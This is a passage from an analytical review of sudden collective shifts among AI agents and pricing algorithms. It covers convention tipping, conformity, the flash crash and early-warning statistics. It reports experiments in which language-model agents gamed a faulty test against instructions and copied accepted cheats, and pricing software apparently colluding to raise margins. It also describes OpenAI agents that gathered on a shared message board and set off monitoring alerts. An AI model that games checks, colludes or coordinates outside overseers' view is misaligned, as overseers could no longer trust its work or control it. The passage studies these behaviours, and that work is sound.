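In real systems, some agents have many more contacts than others. Passaro and colleagues placed committed agents at different positions in networks of 10,000 simulated agents and measured the median critical mass, the share of committed agents that overturned a convention in half of the runs. On the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, this share was 3% when the committed agents were the best-connected ones, 16% when they were chosen at random and 35% when they were the worst-connected.

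These figures look very different, but most of the difference comes from how often the committed agents meet others. Passaro and colleagues chose a random link for each meeting, so an agent with ten times as many contacts took part in ten times as many meetings. Each meeting has two places. The networks' distributions of contacts give the approximate share of all places that the committed agents fill at the critical mass:

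| Network | Committed agents | Median critical mass | Share of places in meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal contacts | Best connected | 3% | 16% |
| Very unequal contacts | Random | 16% | 16% |
| Very unequal contacts | Worst connected | 35% | 17% |
| Nearly equal contacts | Best connected | 6% | 13% |
| Nearly equal contacts | Random | 13% | 13% |
| Nearly equal contacts | Worst connected | 15% | 13% |

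Within each network, the conventions changed when committed agents took part in about the same share of meetings, wherever those agents were. Counting their meetings could therefore be a better way to assess a group's vulnerability than counting the agents themselves. The advantage of well-connected agents also depends on how meetings arise. If every agent started equally many meetings and picked a contact at random, the best-connected agents would take part in only about five times as many meetings as the worst-connected, instead of nearly 13 times as many.

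The medians combine very different cases. In 27 of the combinations that Passaro and colleagues tested, at least 95% of the agents had to be committed. The effect of the network also varied by model. When committed agents were placed at random, the median critical mass for overturning the strong word in groups based on Phi-4 was 29% if any agent could meet any other, but 13% if each had four contacts. In groups based on Llama 3.1, limiting contacts in the same way raised the median from 24% to 31%. A test in which all agents can meet may therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a convention would hold in a deployed network.

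### Shifts without committed agents

In all these critical-mass measurements, the experimenters introduced the committed minority, so the results show how a group responds to one, but not how often groups shift by themselves.

Some groups shifted with no committed agents present. When Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups based on Llama 3.1 in full agreement on the weak letter, the groups abandoned it for the strong one. Passaro and colleagues found the same in 15 of their conditions, all with Llama 3.1 and all involving the same two pairs of words. *Indirect tipping* reports another case with a DeepSeek model.

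These groups may never have been in a metastable state. According to the equations in Flint and colleagues' group-size study, agreement on the strong word is stable for most models and word pairs, while agreement on the weak word is stable for some and unstable for others. If it is unstable, a group whose memories are all filled with the weak word keeps using it only until a few agents happen to try the strong word, whose use then grows without further chance events.

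Running the same test with groups of different sizes would help show whether a convention is unstable or metastable, because a larger group should abandon an unstable convention sooner but a metastable one much later.

Starting a group in full agreement on the weak word also creates a situation that may rarely arise naturally, because large groups nearly always settle on the strong word. But a group could settle on the weak word by chance while small and then grow. In simulations, 28% of ten-agent GPT-4o groups agreed on the weak word. If newcomers adopted it too, the group might keep an unstable or weakly stable convention for some time and then abandon it without planted agents or any other outside cause. This is a prediction of the models and was not observed in these experiments.

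### Following the majority

Agents that can see everyone's choice may hold a convention much more firmly. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave agents no memory. Each agent in turn saw a list of the others' current choices between two meaningless options and then made its own. The prompt contained no instruction to agree with anyone.

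Let m be the share of the group choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. For nearly all of the ten models they tested, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)].

This is a form of the logit rule, with the size of the majority in place of the payoffs. A higher β means that agents follow the majority more reliably. Below β = 1, no lasting majority forms. Above it, one option gains a majority, but full agreement requires a higher value. Once everyone agrees, each agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents produces less than one dissenter per round only if

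β > ½ ln N.

For 1,000 agents, the minimum β needed in practice for full agreement is about 3.5. In most models β fell as the group grew, so full agreement became practically impossible beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues put that size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the minimum at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

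These sizes depend heavily on the requirement that all agents agree. With β = 2, a group of 1,000 would settle with about 98% of its agents on one side but would almost never agree completely. A group too large for unanimity can still have a very stable majority.

Strong conformity explains long plateaus much better than sudden shifts. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the speed at which GPT-4 Turbo agents reached agreement using a conformity rule with β = 3.75. If that rule also holds for rare dissent, 50 agents in full agreement would take more than 10²⁵ rounds on average to switch to the other option. Sandholm made the same objection to the models of coinciding errors. Something else would have to cause the shift, such as committed agents, a fault that affects everyone or a real difference between the options. De Marzo and colleagues shuffled the two names to remove any such difference,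 because the models were biased towards some names. The bias towards "yes" over "no" was too strong for shuffling to remove.

The experiment also had no right answer, reward or consequences. De Marzo says in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) that it demonstrates a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that two follow-up studies suggest conformity can also lead agents to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

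### The spread of cheating

A behaviour can also spread without a majority. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the test. They could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

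Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled by whether the automatic check had accepted it. 94% of agents cheated when their record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One accepted example had most of the effect:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
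|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting figure probably comes from a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Cheating also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

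In a group that follows the majority, a single dissenter usually has little effect. Vaid's agents needed only one example, so little kept a team honest once an accepted cheat appeared in its record. A long plateau of honesty was possible only if the first cheat came late, but 33% of the team agents cheated in the first round, while their record was still empty.

The examples may have worked as permission to cheat, as a demonstration of how to do it, or as both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the acceptance was marked in the record as reversed by an audit, which supports permission. But a demonstration was often enough. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Much of the effect did not require a teammate. When an accepted cheat was presented as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all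 84 when it was presented as a teammate's.

Cheating spread more slowly in networks where no shared record reached everyone. Vaid built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 could choose. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose every round, from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. This looks more like steady growth than a sudden shift.

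Only the planted agent's six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents, could see its code in the first round, so most of the 11% that cheated early must have started independently. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests a shared cause, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those with an empty record. But agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than others (44% against 2%), so copying probably contributed to the later growth. Running the same networks without the planted cheater would show how much it added.

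Networks that worked on a second problem also contained a planted cheater, but all 3,055 agents that Vaid counted in them across the rounds followed the rule. The experiment used only two problems, so it can't show how common either result is.

Whether the habit of cheating lasted depended on what the agents remembered. Agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they stayed in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, respectively. The models' weights were fixed, and ending the conversation removed most of the effect.

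### Honest warnings

A warning from an honest agent helped most when it arrived before the system had accepted a cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

A second warning reduced cheating further. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings. The message's placement also mattered. An honest agent's note in the record, placed above its own code, made almost no difference; 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without the note.

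In the networks, 12% of agents were cheating three rounds later when the honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they did not. But Vaid had planted those honest agents, which made up a quarter of each network. A deployed group might have far fewer agents that reliably notice a fault and report it.

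## Records of deployed agents and pricing software

Researchers have to rely on existing records to find out whether long plateaus and sudden collective shifts happen outside the laboratory, because nobody plants stubborn agents in a working market or restarts the market from a saved state. These records usually show what the agents did but not which programs they ran. The most careful study of this kind is about petrol prices in Germany.

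### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority within a minute. Assad, Clark and colleagues used these reports in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) to study pricing software that became widely available to the stations in 2017. The software resets a station's price based on its sales, its costs and its rivals' prices. According to the companies that sell it, most stations let it run without human intervention.

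Stations don't disclose whether they use such software, so the researchers inferred it. In a draft of the same paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) tracked three markers: how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each marker, they looked for the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017. The accepted version, which Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise, replaced the size of price changes with reactions to oil-price and weather shocks, and about 20% qualified.

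Some of these stations could have been labelled adopters by chance. If the three weeks were spread randomly over the three-year record, two would fall within four weeks of each other at about 15% of stations. But random weeks would not cluster in mid-2017, and mislabelled stations would tend to hide an effect of the software rather than create one.

Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect their margins, such as how well they are managed. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since head offices often support new technology. The result depends on this step, because a simpler comparison of station margins showed almost no effect. The estimated effect of the software would also include the effects of anything else a head office changed at the same time.

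With this adjustment, the average margin did not clearly change at stations with no competitor in their postcode, or in two-station postcodes where only one station adopted the software. Where both adopted it, the margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%. A lone station can use the software but has no local rival to interact with, so it serves as a rough control. This is fairly good evidence that interaction between the rivals' pricing mattered.

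The size of the rise is much less certain. The standard error in the 2021 draft implies a 95% range of about 10% to 66%. For markets where every station adopted, the estimate was 28% in Assad and colleagues' 2020 draft. It was almost 40% in Clark and Ershov's summary, which also covers markets with three stations. MSI (2024), the Marketing Science Institute's notice of a talk by Ershov, gives 30%. All three figures are well within the 95% range.

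### The year before margins rose

The 2021 draft reports that margins in two-station markets did not change for about a year after both stations adopted, then rose gradually. Clark and Ershov's later summary does not mention the delay. The draft's estimates, with 95% ranges calculated from its standard errors, are:

| Time since both stations adopted | Change in margin (cents per litre) | 95% range | Change in the chance of matching a rival's price cut within five minutes |
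|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 | +6 percentage points |
| 7 to 12 months | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 | +8 percentage points |
| Over 12 months | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 | +23 percentage points |

(The last column counts any price cut that follows a rival's cut within five minutes, whatever its size.)

These figures show less of a plateau than the draft's wording suggests. The first two changes in margin were not statistically significant, but they may not have been zero. A steady rise of 0.2 cents a month from the day of adoption would have produced average increases of 0.6, 1.8 and about 3 cents over the three periods, each within the range for its period. The stations' reactions to price cuts had also begun to change in the first six months.

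The estimates for later months are the least reliable. The record ends in December 2018, so a market that adopted in mid-2017 contributes only about 18 months of data after adoption. In the draft's estimates for the period after the first year, undercutting fell by 21 percentage points. Undercutting means that the station that is usually more expensive charges less than its rival. This happened on only about 10% of days in markets without adopters, so the estimate can't be taken literally.

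These averages could also hide jumps in single markets, which only a separate plot for each market would show.

### Slow learning and its rivals

Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs slowly learned from each other that undercutting is unprofitable, because the other station immediately cuts its price too. They compare the delay with simulations by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in which the margins of competing Q-learners hardly changed for more than 500,000 periods.

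In a real market, the time taken by 500,000 periods depends on the length of each period. They last 347 days if a period is one minute, and nearly five years if it is five minutes. A station that learned only when it changed its price, ten times a day, would need 137 years. The match with the German delay is therefore weak evidence for slow learning.

Training the programs on past data before use would shorten the wait. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that Eschenbaum and colleagues found in 2022 that simulated collusion broke down when they moved the programs from their training environment to a different market. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) replicated Calvano and colleagues' finding that simulated programs learn to collude, but it did not test what happened in Germany.

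It is also unclear whether the stations' software learned in this way. Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing. The 2021 draft examines a published description of a program from one supplier, the Danish company a2i Systems. The program predicts results from past data, and the description mentions no deliberate price experiments. Trade publications linked the company to Germany, but it told the researchers that it had never been active there.

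The draft tests two other explanations. The first is that the programs fail to learn how to compete, but then margins should have been high from the start and perhaps fallen later. The second comes from Brown and MacKay. Their paper, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, shows that simple programs that react to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. In their model, prices are higher when one firm has much better pricing technology than the other. The draft found no clear change in the margins of stations whose only rival had adopted, which counts against this explanation in the German market.

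Another possibility is that both stations might use the same supplier, whose program could coordinate their prices without either station's copy learning from the other. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that nobody knows how many of the stations shared a program, and rates the study's 2020 draft as weak evidence for algorithmic collusion. A lawsuit in California similarly alleges that petrol stations handed their pricing to a common algorithm, as ArentFox Schiff's *California’s New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* reports.

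The slow learners could also have been the station owners, who can change the software's goals and limits and may have needed months to see how their rivals reacted. The 2021 draft cites vitamin and bread cartels, run by people, that took a long time to raise prices, so a slow rise is not specific to machine learning.

Two checks in the draft make some outside causes less likely. It compares markets in the same month, which removes changes that affected all of them equally. Its main findings also hold when it excludes Shell stations, which it does because Shell had promised in 2015 to match nearby prices for its loyalty-card holders.

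No independent team appears to have repeated the analysis. The economics database IDEAS lists dozens of works that cite the 2020 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, and none has a title that suggests a new analysis of the German adoption data. The study is good evidence that adoption by all the rivals in a market raised margins there, but it offers only weak evidence of a long plateau and no evidence of a sudden shift.

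### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

During the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast, according to the official summary that TraderPlanet reprinted. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* twelve days later and a full report that autumn.

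According to the full report, the sequence began in the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The report attributes much of the trading to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second.

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | One investor's program starts selling 75,000 E-minis |
| 2:41 to 2:44 p.m. | High-frequency traders sell E-minis they have just bought, and the price falls about 3% |
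| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m. | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The exchange halts E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Most individual shares are trading at normal prices again |

The investor's program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 100,000, the program would double its target to 9,000 under the same rule, although no new buyers had arrived.

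Accounts differ on whether this program caused the crash. Press reports identified the seller as the investment firm Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the firm replied that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and buyers were already scarce when the large sale began.

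In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and alleged that these orders had also contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders. The plea does not establish how much his orders moved prices that afternoon.

The crash is only partial evidence of sudden collective shifts among learning agents. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared high-frequency traders' records from that day with those from the three days before. The most active of these traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. The market could therefore fall suddenly without its fastest programs learning anything new.

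The crash fits Granovetter's threshold model better. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a large price move. Each pause left fewer buyers, which could push the price past the next firm's limit. But the firms were also watching the same prices, so they might have paused together without one firm's pause triggering another's. They also shared a technical problem. According to ForexLive (2010), the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities lagged by 5 to 20 seconds or more for over five minutes, starting at 2:44 p.m.

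The crash also did not follow much of a plateau, since prices had been falling and volatile for hours. Prices then recovered in minutes, whereas a group that adopts a new convention stays with it. But the crash shows that programs with fixed rules can produce an abrupt collective change through their effects on one another, so researchers who find such a change among learning agents still have to show that learning contributed to it.

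### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its agents post, comment on one another's posts and form communities around topics, much as people do on Reddit.

Early studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found little sign that the agents influenced one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that the average content of posts soon became stable, although individual posts remained varied and the vocabulary kept changing. Agents took little notice of the community's feedback or of those they interacted with, a pattern the study calls "interaction without influence". It also found no lasting leaders and no posts that became popular across the site. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) similarly describes the early activity as closer to parallel reactions than to sustained conversation.

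A stable average like this is a plateau, but it can arise without any of the five mechanisms. If thousands of agents each keep to habits set by their model and instructions, the average stays level because none of them is adapting. A sudden change would then be more likely to come from outside, such as from a model update.

Other studies of the site address different questions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) compares its patterns of activity and popularity with those on human platforms, and notes the ongoing debate about how many of the participants are people. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) examines whether the network of contacts would hold together if certain agents left, which concerns the network's structure rather than changes in the agents' behavior.

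So far, there is evidence that Moltbook stabilized quickly, but none that it shifted suddenly afterward. The first studies appeared within weeks of the site's launch, too early to observe a plateau lasting months.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The events at OpenAI in 2026 look more like the full pattern of a long plateau followed by a sudden collective shift. OpenAI dates the first contacts between its agents to 12 and 13 May, during training. Its monitoring produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on 8 July over 50 agents began using a new shared message board within hours, and that about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July. OpenAI recognised what was happening from 19 July.

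The apparent jump is hard to interpret for several reasons. OpenAI launched large batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so the number of agents on the board could have risen even if each agent was no more likely to join than before. Many agents had the same kind of impossible task, which gave them a common reason to look for help. Some had also been trained while an earlier board existed and may have brought the habit with them.

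The figure of 1,200 is also a running total, which can't fall when agents leave. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so those on the board were a small minority. The counts show that participation rose rapidly, but not that most of the group changed its behaviour.

### Records without a control group

Timing alone can rule out some causes. Software that a station installed in 2017 can't explain a price rise in 2016, and the batches launched on 10 July can't explain the 50 agents of 8 July. But when agents share a task, a model or a source of data, timing rarely shows whether they also influenced one another, which is Manski's reflection problem.

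If agents started at different times, comparing them can help show whether earlier agents influenced later ones. Suppose an operator launches one batch of agents on Monday and another on Wednesday, and each agent has a 5% chance per hour of finding a message board on its own. About 40% of each batch will have found it ten hours after launch. If the agents already there make the board easier to find, the Wednesday batch should find it faster. At 10% per hour, for example, about 65% would have found it after ten hours.

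The total number of users would rise in both cases, so telling them apart requires counts by batch. The batches must also be similar, because a second batch with harder tasks or a different training history may join faster for that reason. The comparison is much more convincing if the operator records each agent's launch time, task, model version and possible contacts, although random assignment to batches would be better still.

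Researchers studying petrol prices don't know which pricing program each station uses, and Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities collect this information in a census. Researchers could then check whether margins rise only when two competing stations use the same supplier, which would point to a common program, or also when their suppliers differ. If the census included the dates of software updates, they could also check whether margins rose a similar length of time after each station adopted the program or soon after the supplier changed it.

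## Can a shift be forecast?

A forecast of a collective shift can give its date, the chance that it happens within some period, or the size of the push that would cause it. Researchers can often estimate one of these without the others. An operator may know, for example, that five stubborn agents would overturn a convention, but not whether five such agents will ever appear.

Most attempts to forecast when a shift will happen rely on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the point where its equilibrium disappears. Ecologists and climate scientists have tested this sign far more than researchers who study learning agents have.

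### How slower recovery shows in a record

Suppose that a group stays near an equilibrium while small disturbances keep moving it away. Let x be its distance from the equilibrium, such as the share of agents cooperating minus the usual share. At each step, a fraction p of the old distance survives and fresh noise with variance s² arrives:

new x = p × old x + noise.

The fresh noise has nothing to do with the old x, so the correlation between successive values of x, the lag-one autocorrelation, equals p. The surviving part contributes p²V to the variance V and the noise contributes s². In a steady record V stays the same from step to step, so V = p²V + s², which gives

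V = s² / (1 − p²).

As the equilibrium nears its bifurcation, p approaches 1, and both the autocorrelation and the variance rise:

| Autocorrelation p | Steps for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance | Independent measurements that 100 successive ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 s² | 60 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 s² | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 s² | 1 |

The last column applies to estimates of the variance. Successive values resemble each other more as p rises, so each one adds less information, and the signal is hardest to measure when it is strongest.

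It can also come late. In the Stag Hunt, rising exploration destroys the stag equilibrium at a temperature T of about 0.363. If a large group plays this game and every agent revises its choice each round by the softmax rule, a small change in the share x choosing stag leads to a change 2.5x(1 − x)/T times as large in the next round. That multiplier is p:

| Temperature | Share choosing stag | p | Variance |
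|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.09 | 1.0 s² |
| 0.3 | 94.8% | 0.41 | 1.2 s² |
| 0.35 | 88.3% | 0.74 | 2.2 s² |
| 0.36 | 85.2% | 0.88 | 4.3 s² |
| 0.3625 | 83.2% | 0.96 | 13 s² |

When the temperature has covered 96% of the distance from zero to the bifurcation, slower recovery has only about doubled the variance.

The noise also changes with temperature. If N agents choose independently, s² is x(1 − x)/N, which is about 1,100 times as large at a temperature of 0.3 as at 0.1. The measured variance therefore rises sharply long before recovery slows much, because the agents explore more. It would do so even in a game without a bifurcation.

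Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, accept a warning only if variance and autocorrelation rise together. A rise in variance alone can mean that the noise has grown. If only autocorrelation rises, a bifurcation could be approaching only if the noise happened to shrink just enough to offset the expected rise in variance.

### Which shifts give warning

Critical slowing down precedes a slow approach to a bifurcation. Other causes of a shift need not produce it, although some of them allow a different kind of forecast:

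| Cause of the shift | Sign in behaviour beforehand | What a forecast can give |
|---|---|---|
| Slow approach to a bifurcation | Slower recovery | Roughly how far the parameter still has to move |
| Chance escape | None | A rate |
| Conditions that change faster than agents adapt | A growing lag | The fastest safe change |
| Regular cycle | Earlier stays of similar length | A date |
| Slow hidden change | Often none | A date, if someone logs the hidden quantity |
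| Sudden outside push | None | The size of push that would be enough |

Even a bifurcation gives a usable warning only if the parameter drifts much more slowly than the system recovers, and the slowest part of the recovery is much slower than the rest. Ashwin and colleagues point out that there is no general reason for a given system to meet these conditions. The type of bifurcation also matters. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review from ecology, describes the saddle-node, in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge, as the best-understood case, and cautions that less familiar transitions may show the opposite pattern.

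Ditlevsen and Johnsen compared a bifurcation with a chance escape by simulating a ball in a landscape with two wells. In one run they slowly removed the well that held the ball, and both variance and autocorrelation rose before the ball left. Noise carried it over the shrinking hill slightly before the well disappeared. In the other run they left the landscape unchanged and waited for noise to move the ball, and neither measure rose.

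Ditlevsen and Johnsen then examined a Greenland ice core that records abrupt jumps between a cold and a warm climate during the last ice age. None of the jumps followed a significant rise in variance and autocorrelation. The waits between jumps also fitted an exponential distribution, as expected if the chance of a jump never changes. They concluded that noise caused the jumps and that forecasting similar ones might be "wishful thinking".

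Records of past shifts can seem to contain warning signs even when the shifts happened by chance. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) selected moments in simulations when noise had pushed a system unusually far from its equilibrium. The usual warning pattern appeared before these moments even in systems with only one stable state, where no shift was possible. A researcher who collects only records that end in a shift can therefore find a "signal" with no predictive value. To check for this, researchers need to compare them with records of groups that did not shift.

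A forecaster can give only a rate for shifts that happen by chance. For example, the ten agents who needed four simultaneous errors to leave convention B have about a 10% chance of leaving it in any 100 rounds. In a real group, the forecaster must estimate the rate from past shifts or from a model of how the agents err.

If a group has no recorded shifts, a year without one is weak evidence that the next year will also pass without one. After N rounds without a shift, the rate could be as high as about 3/N per round, at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, the chance of a shift in the next N rounds would be 95%.

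Forecasting a shift caused by conditions changing too fast requires estimating how fast the equilibrium moves. Suppose that agents close a tenth of the gap to their equilibrium at each step, so the fraction that remains, p, is 0.9, while changing payoffs move the equilibrium by r per step. The agents end up trailing it by r/(1 − p), or 10r. If the edge of the basin of attraction is 0.3 away from the equilibrium, they leave the basin once r exceeds 0.03. Their recovery doesn't slow beforehand, because p stays at 0.9.

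Ashwin and colleagues derive a criterion of this form, but it can set the speed limit too high. In their simplest curved landscape, the pull towards the equilibrium weakens as the system falls behind, so the true limit is a quarter of what the formula gives when the distance is measured to the basin's edge.

The timing of a shift is easiest to forecast when the shift comes from a cycle or a hidden change. In a noisy rock-paper-scissors group, successive plateaus last about equally long, so an observer who has seen several can estimate when the current one will end. For the two Q-learners whose cooperation collapsed after about two million steps, a forecast would require a log of their estimates. When the gap between an agent's two estimates is 12.5, about 1.9 million steps remain before the collapse, but only about 180,000 remain once the gap has narrowed to 10.

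### Recent attempts in other fields

Many studies judge a warning signal by Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently the signal rises. It equals 1 if the signal rises at every step. But *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that a system can also score close to 1 simply because its noise grows. A high score doesn't indicate how far away the bifurcation is, either.

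Masuda's method uses the way the variance accelerates. Near a bifurcation at parameter value u_c, the variance follows

V = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b,

where u is the current value of the parameter and a, b and γ are constants. The exponent γ is 0.5 for a saddle-node and 1 for several other types. At each new value of u, the method fits this curve and a straight line to the data so far. It raises an alarm only when the curve has fitted much better three times in a row, and the fitted u_c is then the forecast.

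In all 100 simulations of a two-well system, the method gave a warning before the bifurcation at 3.08. In one run, it gave the warning at 2.70 and estimated that the bifurcation would occur at 3.19. The earliest warnings came with the least accurate estimates, and those made before 2.4 were well below the true value. Masuda calls the accuracy of the estimates moderate.

These were favourable conditions, with 100 measurements at each value of the parameter. The forecast also gives only the parameter value at which the shift will happen, which can be converted to a date only if someone knows how fast the parameter will change. Developers who follow a fixed exploration schedule know this, so a training run may be one of the easier places to try the method.

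Some systems also flicker before they shift, meaning that noise carries them briefly into the other state and back. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a neural network to recognise flickering, using 4,000 simulated records, half of which flickered. They tested it on six simulated systems that were not in its training data. As a control, they temporarily raised the noise in systems that were nowhere near a bifurcation. Variance barely distinguished flickering from the control, while the network did much better on all six systems.

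There is less evidence from real records. The network detected flickering before two dormice entered hibernation and before a past climate shift in Ethiopia, but missed it in two other dormice. The authors partly present these misses as evidence that the method avoids false alarms, although they also describe both records as containing flickering. They did not test real records without a transition, so the false-alarm rate outside simulations is unknown. Also, not every shift follows a period of flickering.

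Long records are often unavailable, so other researchers compare many parts of a system at one moment. For a group of agents, this could mean measuring how much their cooperation rates differ. But agents with different positions in a network behave differently even when the group is stable. In simulations reported in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026), the raw variance between parts fell rather than rising as the system approached a tipping point caused by weakening links.

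They fix this by subtracting each part's own earlier average before calculating the variance. They tried this on 40 networks under ten sets of conditions. In eight of the ten, the corrected variance clearly accelerated before the shift on at least 85% of the networks, and the lowest figure across all ten was 60%. It still performed well when up to 80% of the parts were missing from the data.

This approach misses changes that affect every agent equally, which matters for collective shifts. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, proves that the expected variance between parts is the sum of two terms, one from their lasting differences and one from their fluctuations. A fluctuation that moves every part by the same amount adds nothing to either term. For example, if every agent's cooperation rate drops by five percentage points at once, the differences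 between agents stay the same. An observer who expects agents to move together should therefore also track the group average over time.

A few well-chosen agents may be enough for such monitoring. In *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, Kato and Masuda (2026) simulated networks of oscillators that fall into step as the links between them strengthen. By two measures of success, watching four oscillators out of 100, or five out of 217, gave warnings almost as good as watching all of them. But Kato and Masuda chose those few by first observing every oscillator, ideally close to the transition, and someone who starts monitoring a new group lacks that information.

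### The bee colonies

A study of honey bees shows how a sound theory can still fail to give useful warnings. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) sets out three separate requirements. The system must be capable of the right kind of transition, the available measurements must reveal the signal, and the signal must distinguish the colonies that will collapse from those that won't.

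Bee colonies met the first requirement in three models, where a slow rise in the death rate of foraging bees led to a bifurcation that should produce critical slowing down. The second requirement was much harder to meet. In simulations, the signal became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, and one year of data never gave a lasting signal, however often the researchers sampled it.

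Proverbio and colleagues then analysed temperatures from ten real hives. Five had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed, while five received treatment and survived. The researchers scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for a coin toss:

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
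| Lag-one autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The simplest indicator, a falling mean, did best. But with five hives in each group, chance alone would typically move a score by about 0.19, so none of the scores is clearly different from a coin toss. The study is good evidence that the usual indicators were of little use here, but it had too few hives to rank them reliably.

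Part of the problem was measuring temperature, which stayed steady for weeks in several hives while the number of bees fell. Similarly, cooperation in a group of learning agents can stay near 100% while the agents' readiness to retaliate gradually declines. The noise in the hives also differed from the kind the theory assumes, and the bees' death rate may have changed too quickly for a warning to develop.

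### A community of language-model agents that can collapse

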